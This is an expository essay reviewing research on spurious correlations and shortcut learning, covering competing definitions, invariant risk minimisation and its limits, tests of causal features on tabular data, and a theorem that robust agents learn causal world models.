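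An unstable cue can still be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes guessing the labels in a new environment from stable features, then using those guesses to relearn how the unstable features correlate with the label there. If the stars and moons had swapped corners, a classifier could learn this from the clear drawings and then use position to classify the smudged ones.

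A classifier can also fail when it relies on a causal correlation. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) consider a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. A is a cause of C, but a model that predicts C from A becomes unreliable once someone sets B from outside the chain.

The stars and moons example is also a problem for the definition. Category causes position in that example, so the correlation is not spurious. It would be spurious if a person had instead labelled finished drawings by their shape, even though the pictures, labels and trained network could be identical in both cases.

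### Four standards in use

Researchers seldom know the causal graph behind their data and usually cannot intervene on the world that produced it. To find out what they mean by "spurious" in practice, Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts. They found 713, drew 200 at random, and kept 49 after discarding irrelevant papers and weak preprints. They then added 16 that the literature often cites. Both researchers coded all 65 papers separately before agreeing on four standards for the correlations a model should use:

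- relevance: those that are relevant to the task
- generalisation: those that also hold in unseen data
- likeness to human judgement: those that a person would use for the same task
- harm: those that are not socially or ethically harmful

Bell and Wang introduce the standards with the hospital token, which arguably fails all four. Grass and position are less clear.

| | Token on an X-ray | Grass behind a cow | Position of a star or moon |
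|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant to what the lungs show | Irrelevant if the label names the animal | Irrelevant if the label names the shape |
| Generalisation | Works at the same two hospitals, not in Indiana | Works in pastures, not on beaches | Works while the arrangement lasts |
| Human judgement | A radiologist would not diagnose from it | People can do without it, but it may help with a distant animal | People go by shape |
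| Harm | A patient may go untreated | Slight, for a mislabelled photograph | None |

By the standard of harm, then, there is nothing wrong with the best-known example of a shortcut.

The standards also conflict in cases that matter more. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic, because those groups attract abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, so a toxicity filter that uses it may generalise well. But the filter will also flag harmless comments in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. Similarly, most nurses are women, yet people may reasonably object to an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman. By contrast, researchers call gender a spurious cue for hair colour in CelebA partly because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang think that inferring hair colour from gender is unlikely to do much of this kind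 of harm.

Likeness to human judgement can also conflict with generalisation. A sign of disease that no doctor uses but that works in every hospital would fail the human standard, yet many developers of medical systems hope their networks will find such signs. It is also unclear whose judgement should set the standard. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research has used participants from rich Western societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere.

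To apply the standard of relevance, someone has to say what the task is. Steinmann and colleagues formally define a correlation as spurious, however strong it is, if it holds between the target and input features that are not relevant to solving the task "in the intended way". In Waterbirds, the bird's features are relevant and the background is not, but if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the bird would be the spurious cue. Bell and Wang make a similar point with an ImageNet photograph of someone holding up a fish, labelled "tench" after the species. The person counts as background only because the labels include neither "angler" nor "person".

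If a spurious correlation is defined as one that fails to generalise, someone still has to choose which distributions count, because every correlation fails under some distribution. Testing only on i.i.d. data may be too lenient. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which acknowledges that a proper definition is difficult, describes classifiers that label images of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird". These errors need not lower a test score, since a test set may contain few such images.

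*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the standard exact. It splits the input into a core feature c and a second feature s, and calls s spurious if both of these hold:

P_train(y | c, s) ≠ P_train(y | c)

P_deploy(y | c, s) = P_deploy(y | c)

One definition counts a cue s as spurious if it carries information about the label y that another feature c lacks in training, but carries none in deployment. This definition is clear, but it excludes two standard examples. In the star and moon experiment, shape alone determines the label, so position adds no information in training and fails the first condition. With the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment. Colour fails the second condition because it still predicts the label there, in reverse.

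### Information and intervention

The broadest definition comes from research on language. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in tasks that require understanding language, all simple correlations between single input features and labels are spurious. If x is a word and y a label, P(y | x) should be the same for every label, because context can reverse what any word contributes. A system that predicts from single words has therefore not understood the sentence. By this standard, a correlation between "amazing" and good reviews is as spurious as one between "pizza" and good reviews. *UNMASK* (2026) similarly counts any attribute that changes the probability of a label as spurious, but tests separately whether a classifier relies on it.

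Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show a problem with balancing individual words. Suppose a training set contains "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, so the set meets the standard. A model can still memorise the pairs of words and call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing is desirable, because some correlations are reasonable default assumptions. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so.

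Similarly, position in the star and moon pictures predicts the label only when both coordinates are combined. A test of single features would therefore flag shape but neither coordinate.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains such results by distinguishing whether a feature carries information about the label from whether changing the feature would change the label. His toy example is a grammar for short reviews, each with a subject, a linking phrase and a description, such as "The pizza / was not / too greasy". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the description.

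1. The grammar first picks a topic and a sentiment together. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4. Negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4.
2. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, and for sushi it is 20%.
3. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a finished review leaves its sentiment as it was.

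The subject is therefore informative, although interventions on it have no effect on the label. Eisenstein calls the lack of effect counterfactual invariance.

A second set of rules gives the reverse result. A positive review uses a plain link and a favourable description ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated link and an unfavourable description ("was not disgusting"). A negative review uses a plain link and an unfavourable description with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated link and a favourable description. The table shows what one can infer from single features for three choices of these probabilities.

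| β₊ | β₋ | Positive share of reviews with a negated link | Positive share of reviews with a favourable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, neither feature is informative by itself. Yet in all three rows, adding "not" to a review or swapping "delicious" for "disgusting" reverses its sentiment. The rows differ only in how often people use each construction.

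Eisenstein concludes that efforts to clean up data should concentrate on features like the subject, which are informative but have no effect on the label. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, for example that actors' names should not affect whether a film review is favourable. He also points out that neither criterion can distinguish "not" from "delicious". Both words affect the sentiment and either can be informative, yet researchers have worried a great deal about models that rely on "not".

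### "Titanic" and "not"

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two ways a word can come to predict a label. The title "Titanic" may be correlated with positive reviews because a search engine returns favourable reviews of famous films. The word and the label are then related only through a common cause, and a model should ignore the word. The word "not" does affect the label, but its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

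Joshi and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential compounding over time, and without "not" the contradiction disappears. A model therefore has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. In terms of probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, "not" is often necessary for the label but seldom sufficient. The correlation can also come partly from how the datasets were made. The people who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, which made "not" more predictive than it would otherwise be.

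Pictures can also contain both kinds of feature. In Kayhan and van Gemert's task with a red and a green block, the label was the colour of the block on the left. The blocks' vertical position correlated with the label only because of how the researchers arranged the training pictures, so it resembles "Titanic". Horizontal position resembles "not" because it determines the label only in combination with colour, and a network that ignored position altogether could not do the task.

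The distinction matters for the usual corrections. Joshi and colleagues compared two cues in the inference task: a pair of exclamation marks, which they added mainly to examples labelled "neutral", and word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. They balanced the data so that neither cue predicted the label, trained a language model only on examples with the cue or only on examples without it, and tested it on the others. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model that had seen only high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially where the second sentence followed from the first. For example, learning to recognise that "the entire week" means "the whole week" does little to help a model infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

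They also tried to erase each cue from the model's features. Erasing overlap substantially lowered accuracy on the group they examined, pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Erasing the exclamation marks did not have this effect.

Reliance on a feature such as word overlap is hard to measure because changing the label while keeping the feature also changes other things about the example. On high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, one model was right 93.6% of the time on the ordinary dataset but only 56.2% of the time on a set built to expose this weakness. The second set also requires the model to understand passives and words such as "probably", which are rare in the ordinary data, so the lower score reflects gaps in grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

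### Intentions and causal facts

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". The bird example is the best argument for this, because changing the task makes the spurious cue the relevant feature, while the pictures and everything that caused them stay the same.

Even a definition that looks purely mathematical has the same dependence, because it takes the true labels as given and somebody has to decide what they are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* defines a shortcut by comparing two features on pairs of inputs. A pair scores 1 if the classifier gives both inputs the same answer and 0 if not, minus 1 if their true labels are the same. For example, a network might classify stars and moons by position when the true labels follow shape. Two stars, one in a star's corner and one in a moon's, have the same true label but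 get different answers, so the score is 0 − 1 = −1. A star and a moon in the same corner have different true labels but get the same answer, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The first pair differs in position and the second in shape, so position has the lower score, which makes it a shortcut relative to shape. If the true labels had followed position, both scores would be 0 and the same network would have no shortcut.

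The opposing view is that the facts decide which correlations are spurious once the variables are fixed. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) develops this view for behaviour that responds to pictures. In its example, a picture may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, depending on two hidden coin tosses. The behaviour responds to the horizontal bar but not to the vertical one. However, the toss that produces the vertical bar also affects the behaviour directly.

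Suppose, with invented numbers, that the behaviour has a probability of 0.1, which rises by 0.3 if there is a horizontal bar and by 0.4 if the toss for the vertical bar comes up heads.

| Picture contains | Probability of the behaviour, for pictures as they occur | Probability after someone edits a picture to look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
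| Vertical bar only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In unedited pictures, the vertical bar predicts the behaviour better than the horizontal bar does. Painting in a vertical bar does not affect the behaviour, because it does not change the coin toss. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause, here the horizontal bar, as the feature that sorts pictures by the probability of the behaviour after editing. The spurious correlate, here the vertical bar, distinguishes pictures for which this probability is the same after editing but different when the pictures are unedited. Neither definition depends on anyone's intentions. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that the two features together contain everything in the picture that helps to predict the behaviour.

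Whether the token in an X-ray counts as a spurious correlate depends on which behaviour is chosen. If the behaviour is a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, editing the lungs would change it and editing out the token presumably would not, so the token is spurious. If the label is the illness itself, editing either the token or the lungs in the X-ray cannot affect it. Chalupka and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the behaviour to come after the image. The variables must also be chosen. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) accepts that different variables can lead to different conclusions about which causal relations exist, but argues that some choices are better than others for causal analysis.

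The claim that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder is therefore right about the choice of task but otherwise too strong. Bell and Wang's survey shows that researchers apply different standards, but it doesn't show that any one standard gives arbitrary results. Once a hospital has decided that the label means lung disease, whether the token has any causal connection with that disease is a question of fact.

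But even with the variables fixed, the causal definition does not capture everything researchers mean by "spurious". Pneumonia causes a shadow on the X-ray, so the correlation between them is not spurious in the statistical sense. In the star and moon experiment, category caused position, so that correlation was not spurious in this sense either. The difference seems to be that pneumonia also causes shadows in other hospitals, whereas the experimenters could change their rule about corners at any time.

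## Whether causal features keep working when conditions change

Many researchers generalise from cases like pneumonia and its shadow, and expect a predictor built on causes to survive a distribution shift. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the reasoning in one equation. If x_C stands for the causes of the label Y, then in every environment e

P^e(Y | x_C) = P(Y | do(x_C))

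Here do(x_C) means that someone sets the causes by intervention. The right-hand side does not depend on e, so a predictor learned in one hospital or state should work in all the others.

### The argument and where it can fail

The argument starts from the idea that separate mechanisms produce the data and that a shift changes only some of them. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the distribution of a cause, P(C), contains no information about the mechanism that produces its effect, P(E | C), so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages using machinery that is much the same across species, although the sequences differ. The assumption is less plausible where a hidden factor influences both cause and effect, or where someone selected the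 cases by their outcome. Schölkopf and colleagues exclude hidden common causes from the outset.

The argument then assumes that the mechanism linking the label's causes to the label stays the same. Social scientists doubt this. Nastl and Hardt point out in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Household income affects whether a family receives food stamps, but each American state has its own eligibility rules, so the same income can lead to different outcomes. A shift from one state to another then changes the mechanism that the argument assumes is fixed.

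Even if both claims hold, the predictor transfers only if its inputs include all the causes that matter. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) prove that a predictor built on some of the causes can look stable in every training environment and still fail when a shift affects a cause it left out.

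"Transfers" also has a narrow meaning here. The theory guarantees that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily large. Under a milder shift, another predictor may be much better. The example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, is simple enough to show how much better:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

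Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 20. The causal predictor, Y ≈ X₁, has a mean squared error of 20. The best linear predictor from both variables is X₁/21 + 20X₂/21, and its error is about 0.95. If the noise in the non-causal variable X₂ has variance v instead of 1 in a new environment, the second predictor's error becomes (20 + 400v)/441. The causal predictor is better only when v exceeds 22, and its advantage then grows without limit as v increases.

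### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prediction problem. In causal prediction, the input X is the cause and the label Y is the effect. In anticausal prediction, the label is the cause and the input is its effect. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes them as two pairs of equations, in which each N is independent noise:

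causal: X = N_X, then Y = f(X, N_Y)

anticausal: Y = N_Y, then X = f(Y, N_X)

The direction of causation determines which distribution we can expect to stay fixed. In a causal problem, the mechanism is P(Y | X), which is what a classifier estimates, so a change in the distribution of inputs doesn't change the right answers. The classifier may still need retraining, because training on limited data tends to produce a simple function that fits well where training inputs were common but may fit badly elsewhere. In an anticausal problem, the mechanism is P(X | Y), so a change in how common the labels are alters P(Y | X), as it did when stars became rare.

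Estimating a quantity from a measurement is also anticausal. If the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the instrument's error anywhere from −1 to 1, a reading of 10.5 means that the true value lies between 9.5 and 10, so the best estimate is 9.75. If the quantity later ranges from 0 to 20, the best estimate from the same reading is 10.5. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend the generative approach for anticausal problems because only P(Y) needs updating after such a change.

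Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal on their account, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the movements that produce the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) says this line of research began with the intuition that classifiers built on causal mechanisms should be invariant. The researchers then noticed that many classifiers predicted causes from their effects. The shadow on the X-ray is likewise an effect of pneumonia, so advice to use only the causes of a label would exclude it.

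The independence assumption also implies that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set, should not help in a causal problem. The extra inputs give more information about P(X), which by assumption contains no information about P(Y | X). In an anticausal problem, they may help. Schölkopf and colleagues compared results from three earlier studies and found this pattern. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language. This is evidence that the direction of causation matters for learning, but it does not test whether causal predictors transfer.

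### Searching for relations that stay the same

Several methods try to identify the causes of a label by comparing environments. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, assumes that the environments differ by interventions on variables other than the label. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the input variables.
2. In each environment, fit a regression that predicts the label from that subset.
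3. Keep the subset only if the errors left over have the same distribution in every environment.

The example with X₁ and X₂ shows the idea and one of its difficulties. Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in another.

| Variables used | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁, the cause, has the same coefficient in both environments. But the variance of its residuals is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so step 3 rejects the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues point this out, and add that the number of subsets doubles with every extra variable, so twenty variables have more than a million. The method also needs variables that make sense in a causal graph, and single pixels do not.

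Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns its own features. A function Φ turns the input into a representation, and a classifier w turns the representation into an answer. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over training environments of R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

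The coloured digits show why this should work. The formula for logistic weights given earlier puts the best weight on colour alone at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the environment where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, and at 2.20 where it agrees 90%. No single weight is best in both, so a representation of colour breaks the constraint. The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, so its best weight is 1.10 in both.

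A constraint that contains its own minimisation is very hard to handle, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the output of Φ by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and measure how steeply the loss would change if w moved:

minimise over Φ: the sum over training environments of R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1

If the slope is not zero in some environment, the predictions are not optimal there, because rescaling them would improve them. λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy. On the coloured digits, IRM was 66.9% accurate in the test environment, where the relationship between colour and label was reversed, compared with 17.1% for ERM.

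### Why invariance in training is not enough

That success depended on there being only one misleading cue. Suppose each digit also had a coloured frame, and the two cues erred independently. In one environment, the digit's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and the frame 90%. In the other, these figures are swapped. A rule that counts how many cues indicate each label, and breaks ties at random, is then right 85% of the time in both environments. The best classifier based on that count is also the same in both, so IRM's criterion does not rule it out. This classifier is more accurate than one based on the digit's shape, but it would fail if both cues reversed.

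In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) model data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies with the environment. They prove that if the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor when there are more training environments than varying features. With the same number or fewer, it relies on varying features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Photographs may have many varying features, and a typical dataset has only a few environments.

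Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that very nearly satisfies the IRM objective and almost matches the ideal predictor on the training distribution. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM for nearly every input, and its accuracy is close to zero if the varying correlations reverse. The objective therefore allows such a predictor, though the result does not show that training would find it. These results also apply to several of IRM's successors, including risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in loss between environments.

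Rosenfeld and colleagues say explicitly that, in this model, the label can cause its stable features as easily as they can cause the label, and that the data look the same either way. IRM therefore searches for constant relations, in which the features need not cause the label. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) argues that a feature can be the same in all the training domains and still be spurious.

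*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems like those that motivated the method, and can generalise worse than ERM. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original guarantee covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse environments.

Controlled comparisons are consistent with these limits. Nastl and Hardt describe extensive image experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, in which no method designed for new domains systematically outperformed ERM. On eight tabular datasets, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM averaged 64.9% accuracy in new environments, compared with 73.3% for a neural network trained by ERM. They averaged over randomly chosen settings, which may put IRM at a disadvantage because it has an additional setting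 to tune.

### Sixteen tests on tables of data

Nastl and Hardt ran a more direct test of the advice to use causes, in which they chose the features themselves. Their 16 classification tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, the input was a row in a table, with columns such as age or education, and the data divided naturally into domains. They trained classifiers in some domains and tested them in others.

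The researchers consulted published research and a medical practitioner to classify the features. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and there is little reason to think the label affects it. The wider set of arguably causal features also includes features that the label may influence in turn and features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain. Anticausal features are ones that the label almost certainly affects, with little reason to think they affect the label.

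The task of predicting whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes had 25 features, and its domains were racial groups. Four features were causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. Some of these can also result from diabetes, since people with diabetes often change their diet and insulin can cause weight gain. Six features were anticausal, among them high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke.

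In all 16 tasks, classifiers that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in both the original domains and the new ones. Classifiers that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the classifiers limited to causal features often did little more than predict the most common label.

Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy dropped between domains, since a smaller drop might justify using causal features despite their lower accuracy. In seven tasks, classifiers with all features had a significantly smaller drop than those with only causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, because the classifier using them always predicted the majority label.

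Anticausal features were available in five tasks. Classifiers using only these features did no better in the original domains than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. For example, high blood pressure predicts diabetes less well than age and habits do, but it adds information to them.

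Methods that find invariances or causes automatically did not change the result. IRM, REx and three related methods did not beat ordinary classifiers that used the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. Another search algorithm classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

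Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of features per task, in case they had sorted the features incorrectly. Almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. They all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

These results undermine the assumption that people who work with such tables can meet the theory's conditions. They do not refute the theory itself, as Nastl and Hardt say. Its guarantee requires the full set of causes, and four facts about a person are nowhere near the full set for diabetes. Using all features may also improve accuracy only slightly over using the arguably causal ones. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, average accuracy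 in new environments was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. A simple neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). Most of the accuracy lost by using only causal features thus came from leaving out plausible causes.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result for a system designed to use only direct causes. The researchers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. The system predicted well, but a version given all the variables did better.

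### When the hidden causes shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute these findings to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor U influences both the inputs and the label. Where U acts determines what stays fixed when U changes.

| Causal structure | What stays the same when U shifts |
|---|---|
| U affects the inputs, and the inputs cause the label | P(Y \| X) |
| U affects the label, and the label causes the inputs | P(X \| Y) |
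| U affects both the inputs and the label | Only P(X, Y \| U), which nobody can compute without recording U |

In the last case, using only the causes of the label can be a serious mistake. For example, three hospitals might treat mild, moderate and severe cases, with severity coded as 1, 2 and 3. Sicker patients get more of a drug, so the doses are 1 to 3 at the first hospital, 3 to 5 at the second and 5 to 7 at the third. Each patient's recovery score is 80 + 2 × dose − 10 × severity, so at every hospital, one more unit of the drug raises the score by 2. Pooling the data reverses the sign, an example of Simpson's paradox. With whole-number doses equally common, a regression on the pooled data gives a 2-point drop per unit, because high doses go with severe illness.

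Suppose the data also include a blood marker that rises with severity but has no effect on recovery. A list of recorded causes would include the dose and leave out the marker, but a regression on both finds the right formula. At a new hospital that treats severe cases with a dose of 2, the true score is 54. The regression on both predicts this correctly, while the regression on dose alone predicts 72.

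Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of the same form, in which the average of U differed between environments. IRM, REx, Group DRO and regression on X alone all learned a downward trend, although Y rose with X in every environment. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment corrected the direction of the trend, and adding a proxy for U improved the predictions further.

Their general theory is less secure. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If φ(X) are the features, Ŷ is the prediction and E is the environment, they claim that under hidden confounding

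I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

Contrary to this account, a feature can predict well without being informative within each environment. If everyone in one state received food stamps and nobody in another did, a feature that revealed the state would perfectly predict who received them, yet carry no information about this within either state.

The evidence that hidden confounding affects real tables is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues found all four kinds of shift in each of their eight datasets. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but a change in eligibility rules could also contribute to it. Their estimates of concept shift are about 2 for seven of the datasets, even though a yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit of information. The case for including proxies is sounder than these measurements because it relies only on the simple mechanism in the hospital example.

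### Causal structure as a hint

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from causal guidance under real distribution shifts. The system automatically constructs new features, such as ratios and products of existing columns. It first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how. They receive a larger reward for improvements that use likely causes, but can still use any column.

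The system scored best on 14 of 15 benchmarks when compared with other ways of constructing features. Malarkkan and colleagues then trained it on American census data from one state or year and tested it on another. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1. GRFG is a similar system without causal guidance.

| Shift | Original columns | GRFG | CAFE |
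|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE had the highest score after every shift, while GRFG did worse than the original columns. This does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE never discards the non-causal columns, and Malarkkan and colleagues did not compare it with a classifier restricted to causes. The CAFE result suggests that causal information can help decide how to combine features, even where it is a poor reason to exclude them.

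This evidence covers only three shifts on two tasks, and the causal labels are uncertain. The main version of the system assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes, an assumption that census data probably violate. In a separate check on the benchmarks, grouping columns by the estimated graph improved scores by 5% to 12% over random groups, compared with 2% to 6% for grouping by correlation, so the graph seems to contain useful information beyond correlation even if its arrows are wrong.

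### From tables to pictures

The results for tables do not carry over directly to images, because the direction of causation is usually different. Reddy and colleagues count 11 of the 16 tabular tasks as running from inputs to label, and in the other five, causes outnumber effects. In a photograph, the presence of a car causes wheels to appear, so the features that identify the car are effects. The road is closer to being a cause, since cars tend to be where roads are. A rule that kept only causes would then favour the background over the object. (If the label is whatever an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, the whole picture is a cause of the label, and the rule excludes nothing.)

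In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) found statistical evidence for this. They trained a network on artificial scatterplots to judge which of two variables causes the other, and it was right for 79% of a standard set of real cause-and-effect pairs. They then applied it to the features that an image classifier computes from photographs of 20 kinds of object. To see which features belonged to the object, they blacked out either the object or its surroundings.

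For all 20 kinds of object, the features that looked most like effects of the object's presence depended more on the object's own pixels than the features that looked most like causes did. This held for 16 of the 20 when the comparison used the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%. Features of the surroundings, which can be causes, like a road, or effects, like a shadow, showed no consistent pattern. The evidence is indirect, since the network worked from image classifiers' scores, not from the objects themselves.

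The dependence on the size and kind of shift does carry over. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) pasted objects onto backgrounds that usually matched them and trained 340 networks, using ERM or methods such as IRM, REx and Group DRO. One test paired objects with random backgrounds, and the other kept the usual backgrounds but blurred or otherwise degraded the objects. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 on coloured backgrounds and −0.88 on photographs of scenes.

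The five methods meant to find causal features improved accuracy on random backgrounds, but all five lowered accuracy on degraded objects with coloured backgrounds, and four did with scenes. The best method raised accuracy on random coloured backgrounds from 29.1% to 41.1% but lowered it on degraded objects from 95.2% to 92.7%.

The random backgrounds are a much harsher shift than most of those in the tabular datasets. High blood pressure is associated with diabetes in every population, so a classifier can use it almost anywhere, whereas a background or a corner of the picture can lose its relation to the label, or the relation can reverse. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore weak evidence that an image classifier should use such cues. It is better evidence against the general claim that features work better the more causal they are. The blurred objects count against that claim for images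 too, because there the intended feature was the one that deteriorated.

Ying and colleagues also trained networks to do both tasks, by adding pictures with random backgrounds and pictures of backgrounds alone to the training data. On scenes, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.8% with random backgrounds and from 71.9% to 73.9% with degraded objects. The best networks gave most weight to the object and a little to the background, so the background can determine the answer when the object is hard to see.

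## Whether robustness requires a causal model

The tests on tabular data showed that a classifier can do well under a shift while using features that do not cause the label. It might still need a causal model of how those features relate to the label to use them well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that it does under certain conditions. Their result is about agents, meaning anything that makes decisions to achieve an objective. A classifier counts as an agent because it chooses labels with the objective of getting them right.

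### The theorem

The environment is a set of variables linked by a causal graph. The agent observes some of them and makes a decision, and a utility U scores the result. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each decision for each observation. Its regret δ is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy, π*:

δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π]

If U is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, regret is the best possible accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with 92% accuracy has a regret of 0.03 if the best possible accuracy is 95%.

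A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, v → f(v). It can fix the variable at a constant, swap yes and no, or add a fixed amount. Richens and Everitt give the example of moving an object in an image. They exclude rules that set one variable according to another because such a rule could create a causal loop, and avoiding loops would require already knowing the causal graph. A mixture of local interventions applies one at random with fixed probabilities, as when an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which corner a star goes in.

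Let σ be any mixture of local interventions, and π_σ the policy that the agent adopts when σ has occurred. Suppose that for every σ

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under π*_σ] − δ

Then, for almost all environments that meet two further conditions, one can work out from these policies a graph G′ and probabilities P′ that satisfy

|P′(v | pa(v)) − P(v | pa(v))| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v that influences the utility, where pa(v) are the direct causes of v. The error γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and for small δ it grows linearly. An agent with no regret thus reveals the graph exactly. With some regret, G′ may lack arrows for effects about as weak as δ, but the arrows it does contain are real. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

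"Almost all" leaves out finely tuned exceptions. For example, if one variable affects only the spread of another, and the utility depends only on the average, no decision will reveal the first variable's effect.

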